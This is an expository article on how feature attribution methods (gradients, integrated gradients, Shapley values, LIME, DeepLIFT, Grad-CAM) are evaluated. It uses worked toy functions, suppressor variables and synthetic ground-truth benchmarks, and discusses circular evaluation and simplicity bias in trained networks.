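# Diagnosing feature attribution methods with controlled synthetic environments

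## Feature attribution and the problem of knowing why it fails

A feature attribution method is a technique for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. It gives each feature of one input (a pixel of an image, a word of a text, a column of a table) a number for its contribution to one output, such as the score for the class "dog". For images, software usually shows these numbers as a heatmap over the picture. Data scientists use them to look for errors and biases in models for medicine, finance and law. They might find that a loan model relies on the applicant's sex, or that an image classifier responds to the background behind the animal.

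Feature attribution scores can be wrong, and for a real model nobody has the correct scores to compare them with. Some researchers therefore work in controlled environments, where they build a synthetic dataset and a model together so that they know the correct attributions. They then change one factor at a time to find out what makes an attribution method fail.

### A function with three features

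Take the model

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1+\min(1,\;x_2+x_3)$$

and the input $x=(2,1,3)$, for which the output is 3. The first feature adds its own value. The second and third share a cap: their sum counts up to 1 and no further, and at this input either of them would reach the cap alone. The capped sum comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, who used it to show how two common kinds of method can overlook a feature.

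Most methods compare the input with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". Here the obvious baseline is $(0,0,0)$, where the output is 0. For photographs, people often use a black image. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence.

A method has the property of completeness if its attributions $a_i$ add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

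$$\sum_i a_i = f(x)-f(x')$$

In the example, the total must be 3. Researchers also call this property "summation-to-delta" and "local accuracy". It determines the total but not how it is divided among the features.

### How the methods compute their scores

The **gradient** method scores a feature by the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the input. At $(2,1,3)$ the sum of the last two features is far above the cap, so a small change in either doesn't affect the output, and the scores are $(1,0,0)$. **Input times gradient** multiplies each slope by the feature's value and gives $(2,0,0)$. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this method has an implicit baseline of all zeros.

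**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$a_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the last two features sum to $4\alpha$ along the path, so their slopes are 1 for the first quarter and 0 afterwards. The scores are $(2,\,0.25,\,0.75)$, which add up to 3. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

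**Occlusion** replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a baseline value and records how far the output falls, so it needs no gradients. Replacing either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone with 0 changes nothing because the other still reaches the cap, so the scores are again $(2,0,0)$. If the method removes both features as a single patch, the output drops by 1, so whether the pair gets any credit depends on the patch size.

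**Shapley values**, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by removing features in every combination. Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $d$ for the number of features. Then

$$a_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

This is the average gain from adding feature $i$ over all possible orders of adding the features. Whichever of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each averages 0.5 and the attributions are $(2,\,0.5,\,0.5)$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that, among methods that write the output as a sum of feature effects, only these values satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions. The values are unique only once we define what it means for a feature to be absent. A method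 can fill in the absent features independently of the ones it keeps, or with values that are typical given the ones it keeps. In an example from *GRANITE* (2026), $x_4$ enters the model only through the term $2x_4$. Under the first convention, its effect is that linear term. Under the second, a correlation between $x_4$ and another feature adds a nonlinear component, although the model contains no interaction between the two.

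Exact Shapley values need about $2^d$ evaluations of the model, which is hopeless for an image. The usual shortcut builds on **LIME**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed. LIME switches features on and off at random, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, usually a linear one:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ keeps its value and 0 if a replacement takes its place. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions. For images the features are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The fit gives more weight to altered inputs that stay close to the original, and the user chooses how much more. In the example, a fit that counts all eight on/off combinations equally returns $(2,\,0.5,\,0.5)$. If the weight halves with every feature switched off, the last two scores fall to a third each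 and the total no longer reaches 3.

**KernelSHAP** is the same regression with one particular set of weights,

$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features left on. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the fit to be exact at both ends. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and every combination included, the coefficients are the Shapley values. With a sample of the combinations they are an estimate.

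**DeepLIFT**, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, works backwards through the layers of a network. It compares each unit's activation with the activation at the baseline and passes the difference down. At a nonlinear unit with a single input, its Rescale rule uses the multiplier

$$m=\frac{\Delta\text{output}}{\Delta\text{input}}$$

in place of the slope. A network can compute the example as $x_1+1-\max(0,\,1-x_2-x_3)$. Between baseline and input, the quantity $1-x_2-x_3$ falls from 1 to −3 and the unit's output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1/4 and the scores are $(2,\,0.25,\,0.75)$. Integrated gradients gives the same answer here, but the two can part ways in deeper networks. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT can even give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

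According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), **DeepSHAP** approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT scores over several baselines. The approximation can be rough. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe it as exact for linear layers and ReLU units (units that output zero for any negative input) with one fixed baseline. However, the example is a network of that kind, and DeepSHAP gives its last two features 0.25 and 0.75, while their Shapley values are both 0.5.

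**Grad-CAM** applies only to convolutional image networks, so it has no answer for the example. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute it in two steps from the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids recording where each learned pattern occurs. Averaging the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of a map gives that map a weight, and the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero, is the heatmap:

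$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The networks in that work used a 14 by 14 grid, which software then stretches to the size of the image. The resulting map marks regions that are evidence for the class and omits those that are evidence against it.

| Method, with baseline (0,0,0) where it needs one | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
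|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input times gradient | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| LIME, weight halving per removed feature | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale); DeepSHAP with one baseline | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Shapley values; KernelSHAP | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Even when the function is known, choosing between the last three rows requires a definition of correct attribution, and there are several. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same difference between integrated gradients and Shapley values on the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ and called a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

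### Disagreement on real models

The methods diverge at least as much on real models, which have no short formula to check the attributions against. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost none of them compared the raw attribution values across methods.

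Krishna and colleagues measured how much six feature attribution methods disagreed. In one test, they trained a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants described by seven features. For multiple defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation). For an image classifier, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP reached 0.90 on the same classifier, but they ranked superpixels rather than single pixels, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

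High agreement between methods is also weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. LIME and KernelSHAP fit nearly the same regression, so some agreement between them is expected. In the three-feature example, input times gradient and occlusion agree perfectly, yet both assign zero attribution to two features that together contribute a third of the output. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

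### One odd result, several possible causes

Suppose an analyst expects $x_2$ and $x_3$ to matter and gets back $(2,0,0)$. At least four different faults would produce exactly those numbers.

The method itself may cause the failure. Input times gradient uses only the slope at the input, so no change to its settings will make it account for the slope on the other side of the cap.

The settings may also be at fault. Integrated gradients with the baseline $(0,1,0)$ also returns $(2,0,0)$, since that baseline already reaches the cap. On real data, *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) studied occlusion-style maps for a network that detects flooding in satellite radar images. Some of the maps contradicted each other even though the study varied only the size and shape of the patches and what replaced them (such as the channel's lowest value or the same pixels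 shuffled).

A third possible cause of failure is a bug in the code. An implementation of integrated gradients that evaluates the gradient only at the input, rather than along the path, silently computes input times gradient instead. Sarpong and Commey caution that the mathematical guarantees in their survey apply to the published formulas, and that software may differ from them.

Finally, the attribution may be correct while the analyst is wrong about what the model learned. Suppose every training example had $x_2+x_3\ge 1$. A model that learned $x_1+1$ would match $f$ on all of them while ignoring two of the three features, and $(2,0,0)$ would be its correct attribution. Real models often differ in this way. Across 20 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction and found that at least one of the top three features differed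 in 76.8% of the pairs. Repeated runs of the attribution method on one model gave identical scores, so the difference came from the models.

Checking completeness can help by exposing the bug in the faulty program, whose scores add up to 2 instead of 3. But the badly chosen baseline passes the check, because the output at $(0,1,0)$ is 1 and the scores correctly add up to 2. The model that ignores two features also passes. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest a longer procedure, which is to confirm that both explain the same output over the same features, compare their baselines and notions of absence, and then measure each method's approximation error. This removes the false alarms but does not establish which method is right about the remaining disagreements.

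Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations in *Unifying VXAI*, stress that people cannot reliably tell by eye whether a strange heatmap comes from a faulty explanation or a flawed model. A sensible-looking heatmap is no more reliable, because a faulty explanation can make a flawed model look sound. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels and watching the output also helps little, since the output may fall only because the network never saw such an altered image in training. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate side effects of altering the data from faults in the model and faults in the method, so they argued from axioms instead. Axioms establish which formula has which properties, but they don't help someone work out which of the four possible causes produced an odd heatmap.

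### Ranking and diagnosis

Benchmarks for attribution methods commonly rank the methods by a single average score. The invented scores below, where 1 is perfect, show how much this average can hide.

| Condition | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features, suitable baseline | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Independent features, unsuitable baseline | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Correlated features, suitable baseline | 0.9 | 0.3 |
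| Correlated features, unsuitable baseline | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Methods A and B tie in the ranking, but A fails whenever the baseline is unsuitable and B fails whenever the features are correlated. A user of A should therefore look for a better baseline. That would not help a user of B, who should check the data for correlations instead. The tie also depends on the benchmark's mix of conditions. B would score well above A if all the features were independent, and A would score higher if all the baselines were suitable.

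Diagnosis, or finding the factor that makes a method fail, requires the separate rows to differ in one respect at a time. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) took this approach and built both the dataset and the network by hand. They presented the result as a laboratory for working out why a method fails and how to repair it.

### Two senses of "ablation"

"Ablation" means taking something away to see what happens, and this literature uses the word for two different operations. Sundararajan and colleagues use "ablating a feature" to mean replacing part of the input with a neutral value, as occlusion does. Zhang and colleagues use "ablating variables" to mean changing a condition of the experiment while keeping the rest the same. Calling the first operation "feature removal" is clearer and leaves "ablation" for the second.

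In the three-feature example, setting $x_3$ to 0 and watching the output is feature removal, which analysts use to study the model. An ablation studies the attribution method instead, for example by running integrated gradients on the same model and input with the baseline $(0,0,0)$ and then with $(0,1,0)$. Selvaraju and colleagues ran an ablation when they left out the last step of Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero. The maps then sometimes spread beyond the target class and located it less accurately. Schlegel and Hänsch combined the two operations by removing patches from radar images to produce their maps and then changing how they removed the patches.

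## Deciding what a correct attribution is

An ablation can show that a method's scores got better or worse only if the experimenter knows the correct scores. These are the ground-truth attribution, and, as in the three-feature example, they depend on the definition of attribution. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) blame the large number of competing methods on the lack of consensus about what "attribution" means.

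### Four definitions

Most experimenters pick one of four definitions. Under the simplest, the important features are those built to carry information about the label. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) places small T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy images of 64 by 64 pixels and takes the pixels of the blocks as the ground truth. In two of its tasks, the T always sits near one corner and the L near the opposite one. An empty corner is then as informative as a full one, so both places count as important in every image. This definition does not depend on the model. Clark and colleagues grant that a model might use only some of the block's pixels, which they call "equally correct", and they chose scores that penalize a missed pixel less than a wrongly credited one. They also explained only models with a test accuracy of at least 80%.

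An output-change definition starts from the model instead. The correct attribution of feature $j$ is the change in the output when the experimenter removes or alters that feature:

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus j})$$

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) prefer this definition because a faithful explanation should expose a spurious correlation if the model relies on one. The definition also applies to inaccurate models, since each feature still moves the output of a classifier that is wrong half the time by some amount.

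Under a statistical-association definition, a feature deserves credit only if its value carries information about the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, state this as a formal requirement, the statistical association property. If a method gives feature $x_j$ an importance $e_j$ other than zero, then $x_j$ must not be independent of the target $y$:

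$$e_j\neq 0\;\Rightarrow\; x_j\not\perp y$$

This is a necessary condition only. It fixes which features must get zero and leaves open how much the others should get.

The last option is to take Shapley values as the truth, together with a rule for filling in absent features.

The four definitions agree about which features matter if the features are independent and the label and the model are both sums of the features. They disagree when features are correlated or interact.

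### A feature that only cancels noise

Let the target $z$ be 1 or −1 with equal chance, and let $d$ be noise that has nothing to do with $z$. The model receives two features:

$$x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

The feature $x_1$ is like a microphone that records a voice over a hum, and $x_2$ is like a second microphone that records only the hum. Their difference equals $z$ exactly, so $f(x)=x_1-x_2$ is a perfect model, but $x_2$ alone predicts $z$ no better than chance. A feature like $x_2$, which is unrelated to the target but helps cancel noise in another feature, is called a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) start from this example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* and then derive formulas for a more general version.

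If $z=1$ and $d=2$, the input is $(3,2)$ and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, removing $x_1$ lowers the output from 1 to −2, so its attribution is 3. Removing $x_2$ raises the output from 1 to 3, so its attribution is −2. Because the model is linear, input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values with the same baseline also give $(3,-2)$. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

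So the methods agree, and their attributions are correct under an output-change definition. Under a statistical-association definition, however, the −2 should be 0, because learning that $x_2=2$ leaves the probability of $z=1$ at one half.

The argument for −2 is that the model needs $x_2$. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the second microphone fails, so the model always receives 0 in its place. The mean squared error of the predictions rises from 0 to 4. If the first microphone fails instead, the error rises to 5, which is not much worse. A score of zero for $x_2$ would mislead an engineer deciding which inputs to maintain. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to drop unused features needs to know every feature the model uses.

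Their argument for 0 starts from other uses of attributions. A doctor compares the highlighted features with medical knowledge, and a scientist uses them as leads for new research. Both assume that a highlighted feature carries information about the target. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a disease affects blood pressure and has no relation to age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model corrects for age, and an attribution method then reports age as important. The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. A hiring model with a weight on sex may be using sex as a predictor, or it may be subtracting a sex-related distortion from another feature so that its output does not depend on sex. Sex can get a similar score in both cases, so an auditor who treats any non-zero score as evidence of bias would judge both models biased.

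Much of the disagreement is about what "changing $x_2$" means. Holding $x_1$ at 3 and setting $x_2$ to 5 lowers the output to −2. But if the hum itself gets louder, so that $d$ goes from 2 to 5, both microphones pick it up. The input becomes $(6,5)$ and the output stays at 1. Haufe and colleagues use a nearly identical example to question whether a model bases its decision on a feature when its output is independent of that feature. The attribution of −2 to $x_2$ also relies on inputs that could never occur. In real data $x_1-x_2$ is always 1 or −1, which rules out $(3,0)$, $(0,2)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$. The attribution is correct for the formula but misleading about the process that produced the data.

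Wilming and colleagues showed that gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP all give a suppressor credit whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. A few methods give the suppressor zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which gives the informative feature 1 and the suppressor 0 in the microphone example. How much this matters in practice is unclear. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are widespread in real datasets, while the earlier *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) calls their effect on explanations in practice hard to estimate. Real suppressors may also carry a little information about the target, and Wilming and colleagues admit that the correct score is then unclear,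 except that it should not be zero.

### When association is too strict

The association requirement has a counterexample of its own. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 1 or −1 at random, and let the target be their product. Knowing $x_1$ alone says nothing about the product, and neither does knowing $x_2$ alone, yet together they determine it. If a feature must be associated with the target by itself to earn credit, a perfect model of this target has no important features at all. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, make the same objection to scoring features one at a time. (They use values of 0 and 1, for which it doesn't quite work, because a 0 in either feature already settles the product.)

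This case occurs in one of Clark and colleagues' image tasks, where the label depends on whether the T and the L are both bright, both dark, or one of each. Each block is bright equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. A feature therefore meets their requirement if it has a statistical association with the target "or is associated to it by construction". The added clause is sensible, but it brings back the label-generating definition for exactly the cases where association fails.

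### Shapley values and the absent features

Shapley values credit features that work only in combination, so they handle the product well. A suppressor's Shapley value depends on how the experimenter fills in absent features. Researchers call the values interventional if the filling ignores the features that are present, and conditional if it takes them into account.

The fixed zero baseline, a simple form of interventional filling, gave $(3,-2)$. For the conditional version, suppose again that $d$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 2. With no features known, the expected output is 0. Knowing $x_2=2$ leaves it at 0. Knowing $x_1=3$ raises it to $\tanh(3/4)\approx 0.64$, and knowing both raises it to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

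$$a_1=\tfrac12(0.64-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0.82,\qquad a_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.64)=0.18$$

The suppressor now has a small positive score, because once we know that the first microphone reads 3, learning that the hum accounts for only 2 of that makes it certain that a voice is present. Conditional Shapley values therefore also violate the association requirement, although the suppressor's score has the opposite sign.

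Researchers have argued for years over whether to use interventional or conditional filling. Sarpong and Commey recount that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended interventional filling for almost all uses because conditional filling confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional filling for risk management, arguing that interventional filling tests the model on inputs that never occur. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on the application, and I think their examples support this.

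One linear model predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and was fitted to survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index is not an input. Conditional Shapley values still give it credit because it correlates with features the model uses, whereas interventional values give it zero. Such credit would mislead a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. But it can help an auditor who suspects that a model has rebuilt a sensitive attribute from its correlates, a use that *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also mentions.

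Chen and colleagues illustrate the case for conditional Shapley values with real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000 plus noise, and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional ones. The ground truth here is the set of genes that generate the label. Interventional values describe the model more accurately, but conditional values match this ground truth better because they also credit genes the model doesn't use.

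Martin and Haufe propose a version of the Shapley value that avoids crediting suppressors. To measure what one feature adds, it treats the other features as if someone had set their values directly, which cuts them off from their usual causes. Their example is a blood test for diabetes in a patient who ate breakfast. Under ordinary conditional Shapley values, a large breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes because it could also explain high blood sugar. The new values give breakfast no importance. In the microphone example, if we treat $x_2$ as the source of the noise, the new values are 0.82 and 0. They no longer sum to 1, so they don't satisfy completeness. Calculating them also requires the causal structure of the data, which is known for synthetic datasets but usually not for real ones.

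### Two features that can each do the job alone

Now suppose the model computes OR, so its output is 1 if at least one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. When both inputs are on, they behave like the capped pair in the three-feature example. Removing one at a time gives attributions of $(0,0)$, while Shapley values give each input one half.

Both answers are based on removing features. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes many attribution methods by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise the results. Single removal and Shapley values can remove features in the same way and examine the same behaviour, differing only in how they summarise the results.

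When either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing one at a time changes nothing, so single removal gives both a score of zero. Those scores correctly show that the output doesn't depend on either feature alone, which may be all someone needs to know when deciding whether a single sensor can go offline. But they don't show what produced the output, since the two features produced all of it. Single removal gives too much credit when features need each other. If the output is the product of two features that both equal 1, setting either to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. Each feature therefore gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2, twice the output.

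| Definition | Suppressor, input (3, 2) | OR, both on | Product, both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the label by construction | $x_1$ only | both | both |
| Output change, one feature at a time | 3, −2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Associated with the target by itself | $x_1$ only | both | neither |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 3, −2 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

### Benchmarks built on single removal

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), the best-known benchmark of this kind, contains 50,500 computer-drawn images of 50 invented bird species. Each species is a different combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To obtain the ground truth for a part, the experimenter redraws the bird without it and records how far the network's score for the species falls. The training set includes birds with missing parts, which removes the unseen-data effect, an output change that occurs only because the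 altered input is unlike anything in training.

For their single-removal score, Hesse and colleagues assume that the model processes each part separately, which they note may not be true of the real model.

The design of the dataset gives reason to doubt this assumption. The available parts allow 2,592 combinations, from which Hesse and colleagues drew 50 at random. Each species has 21 possible neighbours that differ from it in one part, so about two thirds of the species should have no such neighbour in the dataset. If a bird from one of these species loses its beak, the remaining parts still fit only that species. The incomplete bird therefore has the same training label as the whole one, and a network that learned its labels perfectly would give the same probabilities with any single part missing. This is the OR problem with five features. The raw score for the species may still shift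 a little when a part is removed, and the ground truth is a ranking of those shifts.

One of the main findings is that every method was weak at matching the removal-based ranking, across 24 combinations of network and method. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods cannot convey relative importance reliably, or that a heatmap is too simple a summary of the model. A third possibility is that the ranking itself means little for birds whose parts are redundant.

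FunnyBirds also includes a score that handles redundancy better. It compares the highlighted parts with the sets of parts that suffice to identify the species, and any one of these sets is enough. For OR, highlighting either input would get a perfect score. However, a companion score penalises highlighting parts whose removal lowers the output by less than 5%. Both OR inputs count as unimportant under that rule, so the same explanation would score badly.

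Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to three other kinds of data. For images, they turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and dropped three species that had become indistinguishable, leaving 47. For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance of every point from the centre, which gave up to 1,251 values per bird. To remove a wing from a series, they removed it from the image and measured the outline again.

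The tables have three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if

$$0.5\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big)+0.25\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big)+0.125\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big)>0.6$$

There is no natural way to delete a column, so "removal" here means lowering its value by one step. The ground truth is the resulting drop in the network's output.

They tested nine methods, but not all on every kind of data. The methods not yet described are RISE, which hides random regions and averages the masks, weighted by the model's output; two variants of T-SHAP, a Shapley method for stretches of a time series; and LORE, which fits a decision tree to the model's outputs near the input. The overlap score below is 1 if the attributions match the ground truth exactly. The ranking score, reported here for images, is 0.5 for a random map.

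| Method | Images, overlap | Images, ranking | Time series, overlap | Tables, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | – | 0.386 | – |
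| T-SHAP, windows | – | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | 0.784 |

On images, LIME scores worst on overlap and best on ranking. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute its good ranking to the superpixels, which separate the bird from the background but do not pick out the right parts. The overlap scores of the three gradient-based methods have standard deviations of about 0.43, larger than their means, so the differences between the methods' scores are uninformative. KernelSHAP's very poor results on time series probably have to do with its settings, which treated every time step as a separate feature.

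The plain gradient's score of 0.980 on tables stands out. It is a weak method in most comparisons, but here it beats integrated gradients by more than 0.3.

### When the ground truth is one of the methods

The reason is almost certainly the definition. Lowering a feature by 0.01 and recording the drop in the output is the standard way to estimate a slope numerically:

$$f(x)-f(x_{\setminus j})\approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

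The ground truth for tables is the gradient, up to a constant factor. The gradient method scores 0.980 because the benchmark compares its output with nearly the same quantity.

The other methods lose points because they measure something different from the ground truth. Take the input $(1,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ and treat the weighted sum in the labelling rule as the output. Compared with a baseline of zero, $x_1$ supplies 65% of the sum. But the sine curve is flat at $x_1=1$, so lowering $x_1$ by one step changes almost nothing, and its share of the ground truth is about 1%. A method that reports 65% therefore scores lower, although many users would consider that the better answer. Three features have only eight on/off combinations, so KernelSHAP's 25 samples should have brought it close to the exact Shapley values. Its score of 0.601 probably reflects how the ground truth is defined more than any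 error in the method.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, describe the same circularity in perturbation scores, which change features in order of their attribution and watch the output. If the score deletes one word at a time, it is itself an attribution method, known as leave-one-out. They compared three methods on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative:

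- Leave-one-out, which deletes a word, won when the score deleted words (0.541, against 0.477 and 0.466).
- Marg, which averages over likely substitutes for a word, won when the score replaced words with likely substitutes (0.391, against 0.378 and 0.324).
- HEDGE, which blanks out the surrounding words with padding, won when the score padded the unimportant words (0.978, against 0.935 and 0.928).

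The model and the three methods stayed the same throughout. Each method won under the score that most resembled it.

Chen and colleagues' loan experiment has a similar problem. They let applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average and found that the predicted risk of default fell much faster when interventional Shapley values set the ranking than when conditional ones did. For a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the effect of resetting it. The experiment is fair evidence that interventional values suit this use, but its result was almost certain in advance.

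A circular benchmark also hides errors that it shares with the method it tests. Occlusion with the right patches would score perfectly on any benchmark that defines the truth by single removal, even on an OR model with both features present, where it gives both zero. The same benchmark would penalize Shapley values for crediting them. Haufe and colleagues point out that perturbation scores have the same problem with suppressors, because removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse, which seems to confirm that it was important.

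Haufe and colleagues' own definition rewards statistical association, so a benchmark based on it will also tend to favour a particular method. That method is Pattern, which Haufe helped propose and which measures the covariance between a feature and the model's output. But Haufe and colleagues derive their requirement from what people want to use attributions for. They object to methods such as LIME because nobody said in advance which features would be correct, so that "the method defines the problem it solves". They propose that researchers first find out what users need to know, then state it formally, and only then design a method and test it against ground truth.

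Some overlap between ground truth and method is unavoidable, since any rule for computing correct attributions is also an attribution method, even if it is too slow for ordinary use. This is harmless when the aim is to measure approximation error, for example by checking KernelSHAP's sampled estimates against exact Shapley values. For a broader claim that a method is correct, the safest test cases are those where the definitions agree. A feature that the model ignores, and that is independent of the target and of every other feature, should get zero under all four definitions, so a method that gives it substantial credit is wrong under any of them. The independence matters, as body mass index in the mortality model shows.

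## Training a model to rely on known features, and checking that it does

To test an attribution method on a trained model, an experimenter has to know which features the model uses. Planting features that predict the label and training a network until it makes no mistakes doesn't guarantee that the network uses them all, because it can often reach full accuracy while ignoring some of them.

### Full accuracy from half the features

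Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with two training images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The designed ground truth included both objects in each image, and the trained network classified both images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then split each image into two, with the central object in one and the edge object in the other. The network scored 100% on the edge objects and 50% on the central ones, no better than guessing. If the network ignores the central object, an attribution method is right to give that object zero, but a benchmark based on the designed ground truth would penalize the method for doing so.

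This is an example of the Rashomon effect, in which many models of the same kind can be equally accurate while using different information. Zhang and colleagues take the term from the statistician Leo Breiman.

The demonstration used only two images of central objects, so 50% accuracy means that the network gave both the same label. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network completely ignored the central object, but a network that uses the object could produce the same result. Suppose a network outputs "rectangle" when the score $2+3e+c$ is positive, where $e$ and $c$ describe the edge and central objects and equal 1 for a rectangle, −1 for a round object and 0 if the object is missing. The complete images score 6 and −2, and the edge objects alone score 5 and −1, so the network labels all four images correctly. The central objects alone score 3 and 1, so the network labels both as rectangles,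 even though the central shape changes the score by 2.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, provide much stronger evidence. They made 50,000 training images by joining pairs of small pictures, one above the other, so that a handwritten 0 always came with a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. A network could reach 95.4% accuracy using the vehicles alone. Four standard image networks trained on the joined pictures reached 100%, and all four used only the digits.

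To find out which half the networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. The replaced half no longer predicts the label, but it still looks like something from the training set. Replacing the digit half shuffled the networks' scores between the two classes, while replacing the vehicle half left the distribution of scores essentially unchanged.

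Shah and colleagues call this tendency simplicity bias. On one artificial dataset, networks used a single simple feature and ignored 249 others that were more complex but predicted the label equally well. On another, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature, and their accuracy stopped at about 95%.

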